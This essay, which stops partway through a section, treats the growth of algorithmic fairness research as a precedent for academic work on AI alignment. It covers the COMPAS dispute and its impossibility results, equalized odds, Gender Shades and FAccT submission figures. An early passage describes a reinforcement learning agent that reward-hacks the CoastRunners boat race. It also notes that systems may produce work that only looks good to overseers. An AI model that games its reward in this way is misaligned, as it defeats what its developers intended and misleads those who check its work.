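# The growth of algorithmic fairness research as a precedent for academic work on AI alignment

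## Algorithmic fairness, alignment and what it means for a discipline to take up a problem

Algorithmic fairness research studies whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly, and how to measure and correct unfairness. AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Both belong largely to machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data rather than following hand-written rules. Machine learning academics took up fairness seriously within about the last decade, after the public had begun to worry about bias in automated decisions. The public now worries about alignment too, and the growth of fairness research offers an uncertain guide to how much academic work alignment will attract and what that work will be about.

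### A risk score and a boat race

Suppose a court uses software to predict which defendants will reoffend. The software scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 400 people go on to reoffend and 600 do not. Among the 600 who do not, the software wrongly labels 240 as high-risk in group A and 120 in group B. It also misses 80 people who do reoffend in group A and 200 in group B. It therefore makes 320 mistakes in each group and is 68% accurate for both, but people who do not reoffend have a 40% chance of being labeled high-risk in group A and a 20% chance in group B.

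That percentage is called the false positive rate. Requiring it to be equal across groups is one form of *group fairness*, the general term for requirements that some statistic match from group to group. These figures are hypothetical, but unequal error rates were at the centre of a real dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The same problem comes up in lending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, illustrates fairness with a bank that checks its credit-scoring models for unequal approval and error rates before using them. Some fairness research doesn't involve scores. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) cites face-analysis software that performs worse on women and non-white people, and language software that ties jobs to gender stereotypes.

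For alignment, Gabriel and Ghazavi retell a well-known case from a computer game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to prefer the ones that raise a numerical reward. Researchers trained such a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for the game's score, though they wanted it to finish the race. The program learned to circle endlessly, crashing into obstacles and picking up points, and scored highly without ever finishing, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

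The failure in the game harmed nobody, but the same gap between what developers reward and what they want is more worrying in systems with more at stake. Careful checking would narrow the gap, but it takes a lot of time and effort, and people take shortcuts. In Gabriel and Ghazavi's example, if an evaluator judges a cleaning robot only by visible dirt, the robot becomes more likely to drift from its real task. When a system knows more than its overseers, even a patient evaluator may be unable to tell good work from work that only looks good. The search for ways to supervise such systems is called scalable oversight.

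Gabriel and Ghazavi treat both kinds of failure as misalignment in a broad sense, and describe biased decision tools as a case of "social value misalignment". This is partly right, but the two examples differ in who has grounds to complain. A court might be satisfied with its 68% accurate score even though the mislabelled defendants have been wronged. In the boat race, the developers themselves did not get what they wanted. So a system could be aligned with its user and still be unfair, as a lending model would be if it discriminated because the lender wanted it to.

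### Conferences, reviewers and students

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, while many other sciences use journals. The big general conferences include NeurIPS (short for Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the last two letters stand for "learning representations"). AAAI covers artificial intelligence as a whole, and ACL covers language processing. These are the mainstream venues, as opposed to conferences devoted to one concern such as fairness.

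Each conference follows a yearly schedule. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR took submissions until September 25, 2026 and set December 16 for final decisions. Between those dates, reviewers assess the papers without seeing the authors' names, and the authors reply. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track and 20,518 reviewers. The chairs accepted 5,290 papers, about one in four.

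In explaining its submission policies for 2027, ICLR says that reviewers consider whether convincing evidence supports the main claims and whether the finding matters. The organisers call the second judgment "entirely subjective" and add that research communities are "defined by their collective taste in problems and solutions". A correct paper on a new subject can therefore fail because reviewers do not care about the problem. Reviewers who do care may still lack the background to judge the paper, and the NeurIPS chairs concede that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming.

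Workshops are the easier way for a new subject to enter a discipline. They are small meetings attached to a conference, usually a day long, with lighter review and less prestige. ICLR describes its workshops as an informal place to discuss work in progress, and says good ones help to "crystallize common problems" and bring people together into communities. A few dozen people who share an unusual interest can meet there, agree on terms and find out who else is working on it. If they keep meeting, they become reviewers for a subject that had lacked them.

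Benchmarks also matter. A benchmark is a fixed dataset or set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare a new method with earlier ones. In the interviews behind *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use public rankings of language models, all three language-processing researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing results. Researchers in human-computer interaction reported no such pressure, and neither did those in systems and privacy, where formal guarantees count for more. Three people is a very small sample, but the norm they described is familiar. Authors can use a benchmark score to show progress on a problem, but without a benchmark they have to persuade reviewers that they made any.

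Doctoral students do much of the research, and they need publications to get jobs. According to ICLR, institutions use conference acceptance as a signal when awarding jobs, tenure and grants. *Position* (2025), a critique of the AI conference system, reports an output of more than 4.5 papers per faculty member per year, double the rate of a decade earlier. A student therefore has good reason to avoid a topic that may take two years to produce a publishable result.

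*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) reports interviews from a neighbouring area, the use of AI for public benefit. One interviewee described students who do months of engineering "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper" while their peers publish three a year. Another recalled having to "smuggle" such work into a conventional conference by writing a methods paper and adding the social problem as an application. These are individual recollections, but presenting the work this way changes the research by making the method the contribution and leaving the problem that prompted it as an illustration.

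### What counts as uptake

Uptake is a discipline's adoption of a problem. Its signs are papers, venues, funding, academic jobs and courses, some of which represent much more commitment than others.

When a discipline takes up a problem, papers are the easiest sign to count and to produce. A group can write one and move on, or use the vocabulary of a fashionable subject to describe work it would have done anyway. A venue takes more effort, because someone has to organise it and enough people have to submit and review every year to keep it going. Funding pays for students and computing time, and funders may have views on which questions deserve it. A post, such as a professorship in the subject, is a much longer commitment by a department, since the person who holds it may train students for thirty years. Courses reach people who will never write a paper on the problem, and textbooks establish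 which questions newcomers consider central.

The five signs need not move together. Papers could multiply for five years with hardly any academic posts to support the work, and interest could then collapse when the next subject came along. None of these signs shows that anyone has solved the problem.

Paper counts are also hard to interpret because the conferences have grown so fast. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted papers from ten machine learning, language and ethics conferences, which together accepted about 6,900 main-track papers in 2020 and about 20,200 in 2025. If a subject had 100 papers in 2020 and 200 in 2025, its count would have doubled, but its share of accepted papers would have fallen from 1.4% to 1.0%. It would have needed about 290 papers in 2025 to keep the same share.

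Stanford HAI counted 329 papers on responsible AI at six conferences in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025, but their share of papers at the general conferences among the six stayed at around 8%. The rising count could be mistaken for a change in the discipline's priorities, but the share alone would hide the growth in the number of papers.

The number of papers on a problem is the better guide to whether enough people are working on it to solve it, since the problem does not get harder when more people elsewhere work on computer vision. To judge what researchers in a discipline care about, it is better to use the share of papers. Where the papers appear also matters, because a new conference on fairness adds to the count of fairness papers even if the mainstream venues accept no more of them than before.

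### Alignment, safety, ethics, responsibility

Almost nobody counts papers on alignment alone or on fairness alone. The available statistics mostly cover wider categories, which the people who compile them define differently.

Alignment is usually treated as part of *AI safety*, the research on aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists alignment as one of four problems, alongside making systems withstand hazards, monitoring those systems and reducing the dangers of deployment. People often use the two terms interchangeably, perhaps because alignment was AI safety's initial focus, as *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

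Even the narrower term is unsettled. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. Gabriel and Ghazavi distinguish alignment with a person's instructions, intentions and preferences. A system that follows instructions very literally could defeat the intentions behind them.

Fairness is part of *AI ethics*, along with privacy, accountability and the social effects of AI. Stanford HAI counts papers on *responsible AI*, a category that combines privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety, and so includes parts of both AI ethics and AI safety. The number of responsible AI papers could therefore rise entirely because of security research, with no change in fairness research.

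| Count | What it covers | Where it looks | How it sorts papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI, in four subtopics | Six conferences, 2019–2025 | Keywords |
| Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!* | AI safety, AI ethics, and a mix of the two | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025, with some workshops | Keywords, then a language model |
| Silva and Oduro | AI safety and AI ethics, one label per paper | Ten conferences, 2020–2025, main tracks only | A language model reads titles and abstracts |

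How a paper is classified can depend on the sorting rules. Roytburg and Miller divide the number of safety keywords a paper matches by its total of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything between is mixed. Silva and Oduro have no mixed class. They classify interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of models, as safety if it yields general insight into how models reason, and as ethics if its purpose is to explain decisions to the people affected. They leave out research on robustness in narrow image-recognition models, which Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety can include.

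Stanford HAI's keyword search classes only 67% of the 2025 papers at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, as responsible AI. Nearly all papers at that conference ought to qualify, so the search probably misses a fair number elsewhere too. Year-to-year comparisons within one count are safer than comparisons between counts.

### Why compare alignment with fairness

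Fairness research has the same, or nearly the same, journals, funders and careers as alignment research, whereas a precedent from medicine or nuclear physics would have different ones. ICLR's 2027 call for papers lists "fairness, safety, privacy" on a single line of topics. For the 2026 conference, Dieng (2026), in *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop* invited papers on fairness in alignment procedures and in AI agents. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) calls FAccT the central meeting place for research on fairness, accountability and transparency, but FAccT's current call also includes safety among the issues that an evaluation paper might address. Students in both areas face the same deadlines and the same need to publish. The fairness case is also recent enough that the discipline is still much the same, though far larger.

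The two problems are less alike than the institutions. Fairness researchers could study tools already in use and people those tools had harmed, while part of alignment research concerns systems more capable than any yet released. This difference might weaken the comparison a little or a lot, depending on what one wants to predict.

Predictions about academic research on a problem need to cover both how much of it appears and which questions it addresses, because a discipline can produce a lot of work on the wrong questions. A hundred papers refining the test for equal false positive rates would not help a defendant who cannot find out why their risk score was high or contest it. Alignment could likewise become a large academic subject in which nearly everyone works on making chatbots refuse harmful requests, and very few work on how to supervise a system with more knowledge than its supervisors.

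## How a public dispute about bias became a mathematical research problem

Researchers had studied bias in computer systems for twenty years before people in machine learning took up the subject in earnest. Their work contained many of the ideas that later became standard, but few people followed it. In 2016, a news investigation into a criminal risk score led several groups of academics to the same mathematical result within months. By the end of that year, researchers had competing definitions of fairness, a public dataset and open problems to work on.

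### Before 2016

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished bias that a system inherits from society, bias that comes from technical limits, and bias that appears only once people use the system. A lending program that copies the prejudices of past loan officers has the first kind. These categories helped people name a fault, but a programmer could not compute anything with them.

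Methods for measuring bias came from data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, started from civil rights law and looked for discriminatory rules in records of past decisions. They showed that deleting the column that records race or sex is not enough to prevent discrimination. For example, a bank might refuse everyone from a postcode where 90% of residents belong to one minority. The bank's rule never mentions ethnicity, but anyone who knows the neighbourhood can see that it mainly excludes that minority. This practice is called redlining, and the paper gave it a formal definition.

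Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini tried their method on a German credit dataset. *Discrimination Discovery*, lecture slides from the German research institute MPI-SWS, describes the dataset as 1,000 records of bank account holders that many papers about discrimination have used. The journal version of their work cites American statutes on credit, housing and employment. By October 2011, some of them were drafting a joint research plan with lawyers, which *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011) called a "vision statement".

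Theoretical computer scientists began to study fairness at about the same time. Cynthia Dwork had helped invent differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an analysis can reveal about any one person. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) applied similar tools to fairness. It followed a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article about a credit card company that used tracking data to decide which cards to show first-time visitors to its website, a practice that could have steered minorities towards worse offers.

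Their principle was that similar people should receive similar treatment. To state it exactly, they assumed a distance between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are entirely different. The classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of seeing the good card, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. Within those limits the company can pursue any goal, and a standard optimization method finds its best policy.

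Somebody has to define the distance between two loan applicants, meaning how alike they are. Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying such a measure was among the hardest parts of their approach, and imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply one. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, observe that defining the measure would itself mean solving a difficult problem in fairness. They describe algorithmic fairness in the years after 2008 as a niche with "a trickle of papers", and say that academic interest exploded in the two years before they wrote.

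### The COMPAS dispute

Before journalists examined the risk scores that courts use at sentencing, Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them for possible bias. The commission was not conducting such a study in 2016, and ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, did its own.

ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, on May 23, 2016. *Machine Bias* opened with an 18-year-old in Florida who, with a friend, had picked up a child's unlocked bicycle and scooter and tried to ride off on them. The COMPAS software rated her risk of reoffending at 8 out of 10. ProPublica compared her score with that of a man rated 3, and reported that she did not reoffend.

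ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the statistics behind the story. Through a public records request, the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched people to criminal records by name and birth date, with errors in about 4% of the 400 cases they checked. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor violations, and counted any score of 5 or more as higher-risk.

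Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk. Its errors therefore tended to disadvantage Black defendants relative to white ones.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied with another figure from the same analysis. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. This percentage is the *positive predictive value*, and *predictive parity* requires it to be equal across groups. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that the company argued a test cannot be biased if it is right equally often for every group.

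In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp used data the journalists had released to dispute their main charge, that COMPAS was racially biased. They objected that the journalists had tested people awaiting trial with a scale built for people already under supervision, and had grouped medium scores with high ones. The journalists had also not applied the established standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests. Using those standards, the researchers found no racial bias in COMPAS. They worried that a mistaken finding of bias would lead courts to return to unaided human judgment, which they thought was less accurate and possibly more biased.

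*A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, *Washington Post*, 2016) gave a clear example of the company's point. Among defendants who scored 7, 60% of the white defendants and 61% of the Black defendants reoffended. Scores are *calibrated* when defendants with the same score reoffend at about the same rate, whatever their race. A judge could therefore interpret a score without knowing the defendant's race.

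Both sides had the main numbers right but disagreed about which ones a fair tool should equalise across groups. It was natural to ask for a tool that equalised them all.

### Why the two standards conflict

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, at first hoped to build one. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica. He, his student Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan downloaded the data and concluded that it was impossible. Four groups of scholars working separately reached the same conclusion that year.

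The version in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, needs only arithmetic. It rests on an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk.

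Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of one group reoffends, and 30% of the other group does.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk label | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone with a high-risk label | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk label but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
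| Everyone who does not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, the tool labels 60% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend. The group with more reoffenders therefore has more high-risk labels, including more mistaken ones, and fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of its non-reoffenders are mislabeled. The last two factors in the identity are the same for both groups, but p/(1−p) is 1 for the first group and about 0.43 for the second.

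The tool could equalise the false positive rates only by doing worse on another measure. It could wrongly flag more people in the second group until that group's rate also reached 40%, but then only 39% of the group's high-risk labels would be correct. Or it could keep the labels 60% correct and bring the first group's rate down to 17%, but it would then miss 74% of the first group's reoffenders. The conflict would disappear if both groups reoffended equally often.

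In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting the figures from ProPublica's tables into the identity gives the published false positive rates of 45% and 23%. The difference in base rates accounts for only part of that gap. If COMPAS had missed 28% of white reoffenders, the same share as for Black reoffenders, and its positive predictive value had stayed the same, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32%. The theorem guarantees some imbalance, but the amount depends on the tool and on the cutoff its users set between low and high risk.

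Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off between low and high risk. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

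If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of those who don't. Then p·y + (1−p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1−p)] × (1−y). If both groups share the same x and y but have different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool must give every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

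Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to judges who estimate probabilities as well as to software. The researchers declined to say which condition a court should give up.

The proof does not show that COMPAS is unbiased, because it treats the base rate as a fact about the groups, while the Broward figures count arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests for the same conduct. In that case, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and a score can be calibrated to arrests while exaggerating the risk that a Black defendant will commit a crime.

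Unequal error rates can also do harm even when they are unavoidable. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives a longer penalty to everyone with a high-risk label. Under this rule, the average penalties for non-reoffenders in the two groups differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk label added twelve months, Black non-reoffenders in Broward County would receive penalties averaging 2.6 months longer than those of white non-reoffenders.

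Chouldechova also reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. According to ProPublica, the resulting predictions were correct 59% of the time for white defendants and 69% for Black defendants, so predictive parity failed instead. Chouldechova said equal outcomes would require a court to "treat people differently". Broward County officials said they had changed nothing in response to the investigation or the research.

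### From a complaint to a constraint

The incompatibility result explained the dispute but gave engineers nothing to implement. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave them a criterion called *equalized odds*, which requires that predictions not depend on group membership among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that false positive rates and false negative rates must each be equal across groups. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, applies only to people with the good outcome. In lending, for example, borrowers who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

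An older alternative to equalized odds was *demographic parity*, under which a lender approves the same proportion of each group. Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender could satisfy it by choosing good borrowers in one group and careless ones in the other, and that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equalized odds always allows a perfect predictor and becomes easier to satisfy as accuracy improves, so researchers already working on accuracy could take up fairness without much change of purpose.

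"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" turned the complaint about COMPAS into a standard machine learning problem, minimising a predictor's errors subject to a constraint. Its method adjusts the finished predictor, because changing the training might add complexity. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, this requires choosing only four numbers, two for each group. One is the probability that a person the tool labelled high-risk keeps that label, and the other is the probability that a person it labelled low-risk is relabelled high-risk.

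The adjustment can equalize error rates by making one group's predictions worse. Take the two groups of 1,000 in the table, and suppose that missing a reoffender is twice as bad as a false alarm. If the method has only the labels to work with, the best it can do is leave the first group alone and relabel some people in the second at random. Of the 300 people there with a high-risk label, 64 lose it, and 224 of the other 700 gain one. Both groups then have false positive and false negative rates of 40%.

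Hardt and colleagues answer that under their rule the decision-maker bears the losses from poor predictions about a disadvantaged group, and so has a reason to collect better data about it. This incentive is plausible for a lender, who loses money on bad predictions, but weaker for a court, whose mistakes don't affect its finances in the same way. When the underlying scores are available, the method can set a different cut-off for each group, which usually loses less accuracy than adjusting only the final predictions. The paper illustrates this with credit scores.

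The method's inventors also proved that it has a limit. A test for equalized odds uses only the group, the prediction and the outcome, not how the predictor reached its answer. Two situations that most people would judge differently can produce identical statistics, so no test of this kind can distinguish them.

Other researchers built such constraints into training. Chouldechova and Roth note that this can be computationally hard in general, but practical algorithms exist. A doctoral student could now take a public dataset, propose a new way of meeting the constraint and report how much it reduced accuracy. This is a familiar kind of machine learning paper, and reviewers could judge it without knowing much about courts.

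### Gender Shades

A second dispute, which required no theorem, concerned commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these programs in *Gender Shades*. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing test set for such software and 86% of another, so a program could score well on either while failing on many darker faces.

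Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures with official portraits, and these countries elect many women. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, which they divided into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the study's error rates.

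| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rates look tolerable, but darker-skinned women, who were 21% of the sample, accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Comparing only women with men, or only darker faces with lighter ones, would have shown a smaller problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women.

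The African portraits were lower in quality on average, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African photographs, which were sharp and consistent and included people of many skin tones. Error rates were again highest for darker-skinned women, ranging from 24% to 36%. The study does not establish the cause. The companies had not described their training data, and dark skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in that data.

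The trade-offs in the COMPAS case hardly arise here. The software was already nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men, and perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to the incompatibility result. A company could improve its results for darker-skinned women without making anyone else's worse. The study needed a carefully chosen set of photographs and access to commercial products. Other researchers could use the same design to test other systems, and audits of this kind later became a substantial branch of fairness research.

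### Which ingredients were new in 2016

Five things favoured fairness research in 2016: a visible harm, a free dataset, a problem that could be stated in one line, existing discrimination law, and respected theorists willing to work on it. Several of these had been present for years, so not all five can explain the timing.

Discrimination law was the oldest influence on this research. Data miners started from it in 2008, and Hardt and colleagues cited it in 2016 along with two White House reports on automated decisions. The law probably did more to shape the research than to start it. Statutes that protect people by race or sex lead naturally to comparisons between groups, and they gave researchers a reason, independent of any theory of justice, to care about those comparisons.

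Theorists had also started early. By 2011, Dwork, an established privacy researcher, and her colleagues had a precise definition of fairness and an efficient algorithm, but the number of papers in the field stayed small for another five years. Their problem could also be stated in one line, but nobody could apply the definition without first agreeing on how similar two people were. In 2016, researchers asked whether a score could be equally predictive for two groups and also have equal error rates for both. Anyone with a table listing each person's group, score and outcome could start calculating.

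Visible harm is harder to assess, because it depends on who is looking. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army studied a different risk score among 532 men in a work-release programme. The score had wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high-risk, against 27.7% of white men. ProPublica found a similar disparity ten years later and says it followed the same method of analysis. No comparable rush of computer science research followed the 2006 study. ProPublica's investigation reached a large national audience, drew a response from the company whose score it examined, and told the story of a teenager with a stolen scooter. Machine learning was also a much bigger field by then, and courts and lenders relied on it more.

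The dataset was arguably the newest part of the dispute. The German credit data had 1,000 records, while the Broward County files covered thousands of defendants and included their race, a real commercial score and what happened to them afterwards. Within five months of the story, criminologists, a Stanford group, Kleinberg's team and Chouldechova had all used the files. Researchers could take up the public argument quickly because each side could check the other's figures. The data was so convenient that researchers later overused it as a benchmark.

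Algorithmic fairness research would probably have grown somewhat even without the investigation. On August 13, 2016, less than three months after the story, Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo (2016) taught a tutorial called *Algorithmic Bias* at KDD, a leading data mining conference. It covered how to discover discrimination in data and how to prevent it, and a tutorial of that scope depends on years of earlier papers. The FAT/ML workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency had been running since 2014. Chouldechova and Roth trace the wider concern to the use of machine learning for loans, policing, bail and parole, which would have continued without the story.

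The investigation's influence is easier to see in the kind of research that followed than in the amount. It led several capable theorists to study error rates in a two-group classification problem, for which data was ready and a surprising theorem was within reach. We can't tell from one episode which of the five ingredients were necessary. *Gender Shades* at least suggests that some parts of the subject didn't need theorists, though it had a venue that researchers in 2008 had lacked, the conference now called FAccT, which published it in its first proceedings in February 2018.

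## How fast fairness research grew

Machine learning researchers had a regular workshop on fairness from 2014 and a full conference from 2018. Submissions to the conference rose about sixfold between 2019 and 2026, and papers on fairness also multiplied at mainstream venues. Most of the increase since 2020 came from the growth of machine learning as a whole. Fairness's share of machine learning research probably grew fastest between 2016 and 2020, and more slowly after that.

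### From a workshop to a conference

Soon after the FAT/ML workshop started, researchers set up similar workshops on recommender systems, ethics in language processing, and the transparency of data and algorithms. But lawyers and sociologists had little reason to attend a machine learning conference just for one workshop.

In January 2018, the organisers announced a separate conference, then called FAT*. In their press release, available on the ACM FAccT website, they promised to bring the researchers from these workshops together with scholars of law, public policy and the social sciences. A committee of 46 researchers chose 17 papers and six tutorials for the conference, which took place on February 23 and 24 at New York University's law school. One prize went to a paper on how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy, and another to a study of software that screens calls to a child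 maltreatment hotline.

The first FAT* conference sold out with 450 attendees and accepted 25% of submissions, according to ACM FAT*'s call for papers for 2019. NeurIPS, which is far larger, accepted about the same proportion in 2025. The strategic plan that the steering committee ratified on the last day of the second conference listed being a "top-tier publication venue" as the first goal (ACM FAccT, 2019). Doctoral students could now publish fairness research at a selective venue where reviewers already thought the subject mattered.

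In 2019 the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists that has published the conference's proceedings since then. The organisers changed the name to FAccT right after the 2020 meeting. Laufer and colleagues say the conference has played a leading role in shaping the field's research agenda.

Two other conferences cover related topics. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) also began in 2018 and deals with AI ethics more broadly. Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO) began in 2021 and has stayed small, with 13 to 38 papers a year up to 2025.

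### FAccT year by year

The table gives submissions and acceptances for each conference. Some entries are estimates. The 2018 submissions and the 2019 and 2024 acceptances are calculated from acceptance rates that the organisers published. The ACM FAT* 2020 call for papers gives a rate of 25% for each of the first two years. The 2020 and 2023 acceptances are minimums because they come from Silva and Oduro, who counted only papers with usable abstracts in the proceedings.

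| Year | Place | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New York | about 70 | 17 |
| 2019 | Atlanta | 162 | about 40 |
| 2020 | Barcelona | 290 | at least 70 |
| 2021 | Online | 328 | 82 |
| 2022 | Seoul | about 650 | 181 |
| 2023 | Chicago | – | at least 144 |
| 2024 | Rio de Janeiro | 725 | about 175 |
| 2025 | Athens | 812 | 218 |
| 2026 | Montréal | 985 | 325 |

From 2019 to 2026, submissions to the FAccT conference grew by an average of 29% a year, but very unevenly. They more than doubled in 2019, then rose by 79% in 2020 and by only 13% in 2021 (ACM FAccT, 2021). In 2022 they almost doubled (FAccT), but over the next two years combined they rose by only about a tenth.

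The timing of the conferences may partly explain the jump in 2022. The 2021 conference was held in March and the 2022 conference in June, according to *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)*, an entry in the online computer science bibliography dblp. Authors therefore had 15 months between conferences instead of the usual 12. The pandemic may also have delayed work for the 2021 conference, whose chairs said reviewers and committee members had heavier caregiving duties. If so, part of the growth in 2022 was research that would otherwise have appeared earlier.

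The large rise in accepted papers in 2026 came partly from a change in procedure. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025) reports that the chairs accepted 26.8% of submissions that year. For 2026, the conference allowed promising papers to be revised within three and a half weeks and resubmitted. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports that 109 papers were accepted at once and 304 were sent back for revision, of which 216 were later accepted. The overall acceptance rate rose to 33%. At the 2025 rate, the 985 submissions would have produced about 264 papers, so more than half of the 107-paper increase over 2025 came from the higher acceptance rate.

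Attendance grew more slowly than submissions in the early years. Georgia Tech's *Fairness in Machine Learning Conference Comes to Atlanta* reports more than 500 people at the 2019 meeting, and Vector Institute's *Co-led by Vector Research Director Richard Zemel, ACM FAccT Conference* (2021) reports more than 600 at the 2020 one. Attendance rose by about a third in the two years to 2020, while submissions roughly quadrupled, but the growth in attendance is hard to judge because the first event had sold out. That event had about 26 attendees for every paper, so most of them must have come to listen, and many may have later written papers of their own.

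Students were joining too. For 2021, the organisers received 96 applications to a doctoral colloquium, where students discuss their research and careers with established academics. They accepted 84, two more than the number of papers in the programme. Five or six years later, some of those students would be able to supervise others.

The number of reviewers has not kept pace with submissions recently. The chairs had almost 700 reviewers for 812 submissions in 2025, and 640 for 985 in 2026. After rejecting 52 papers for breaking rules such as those on length and anonymity, they still needed nearly 2,800 reviews. A small group of reviewers stopped responding, and the chairs had to find emergency replacements. They want next year's reviewers to handle no more than four or five papers each, which will require more reviewers if submissions continue to rise.

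FAccT's figures include papers on accountability, transparency, law and how people experience automated systems, and they leave out much fairness research published elsewhere. In 2025, the AIES proceedings had 238 papers, compared with 206 in FAccT's. Counting papers across several conferences gives a better idea of how much the subject grew.

### The AI Index count

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* has the longer of the two main series. It uses a keyword search to count responsible AI papers at AAAI, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS, FAccT and AIES. The count rose every year from 2019 to 2025, by an average of 29%.

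Silva and Oduro give the number of main-track papers at the same six conferences from 2020, so we can combine the two sources to estimate an approximate share. Stanford HAI may count accepted papers slightly differently.

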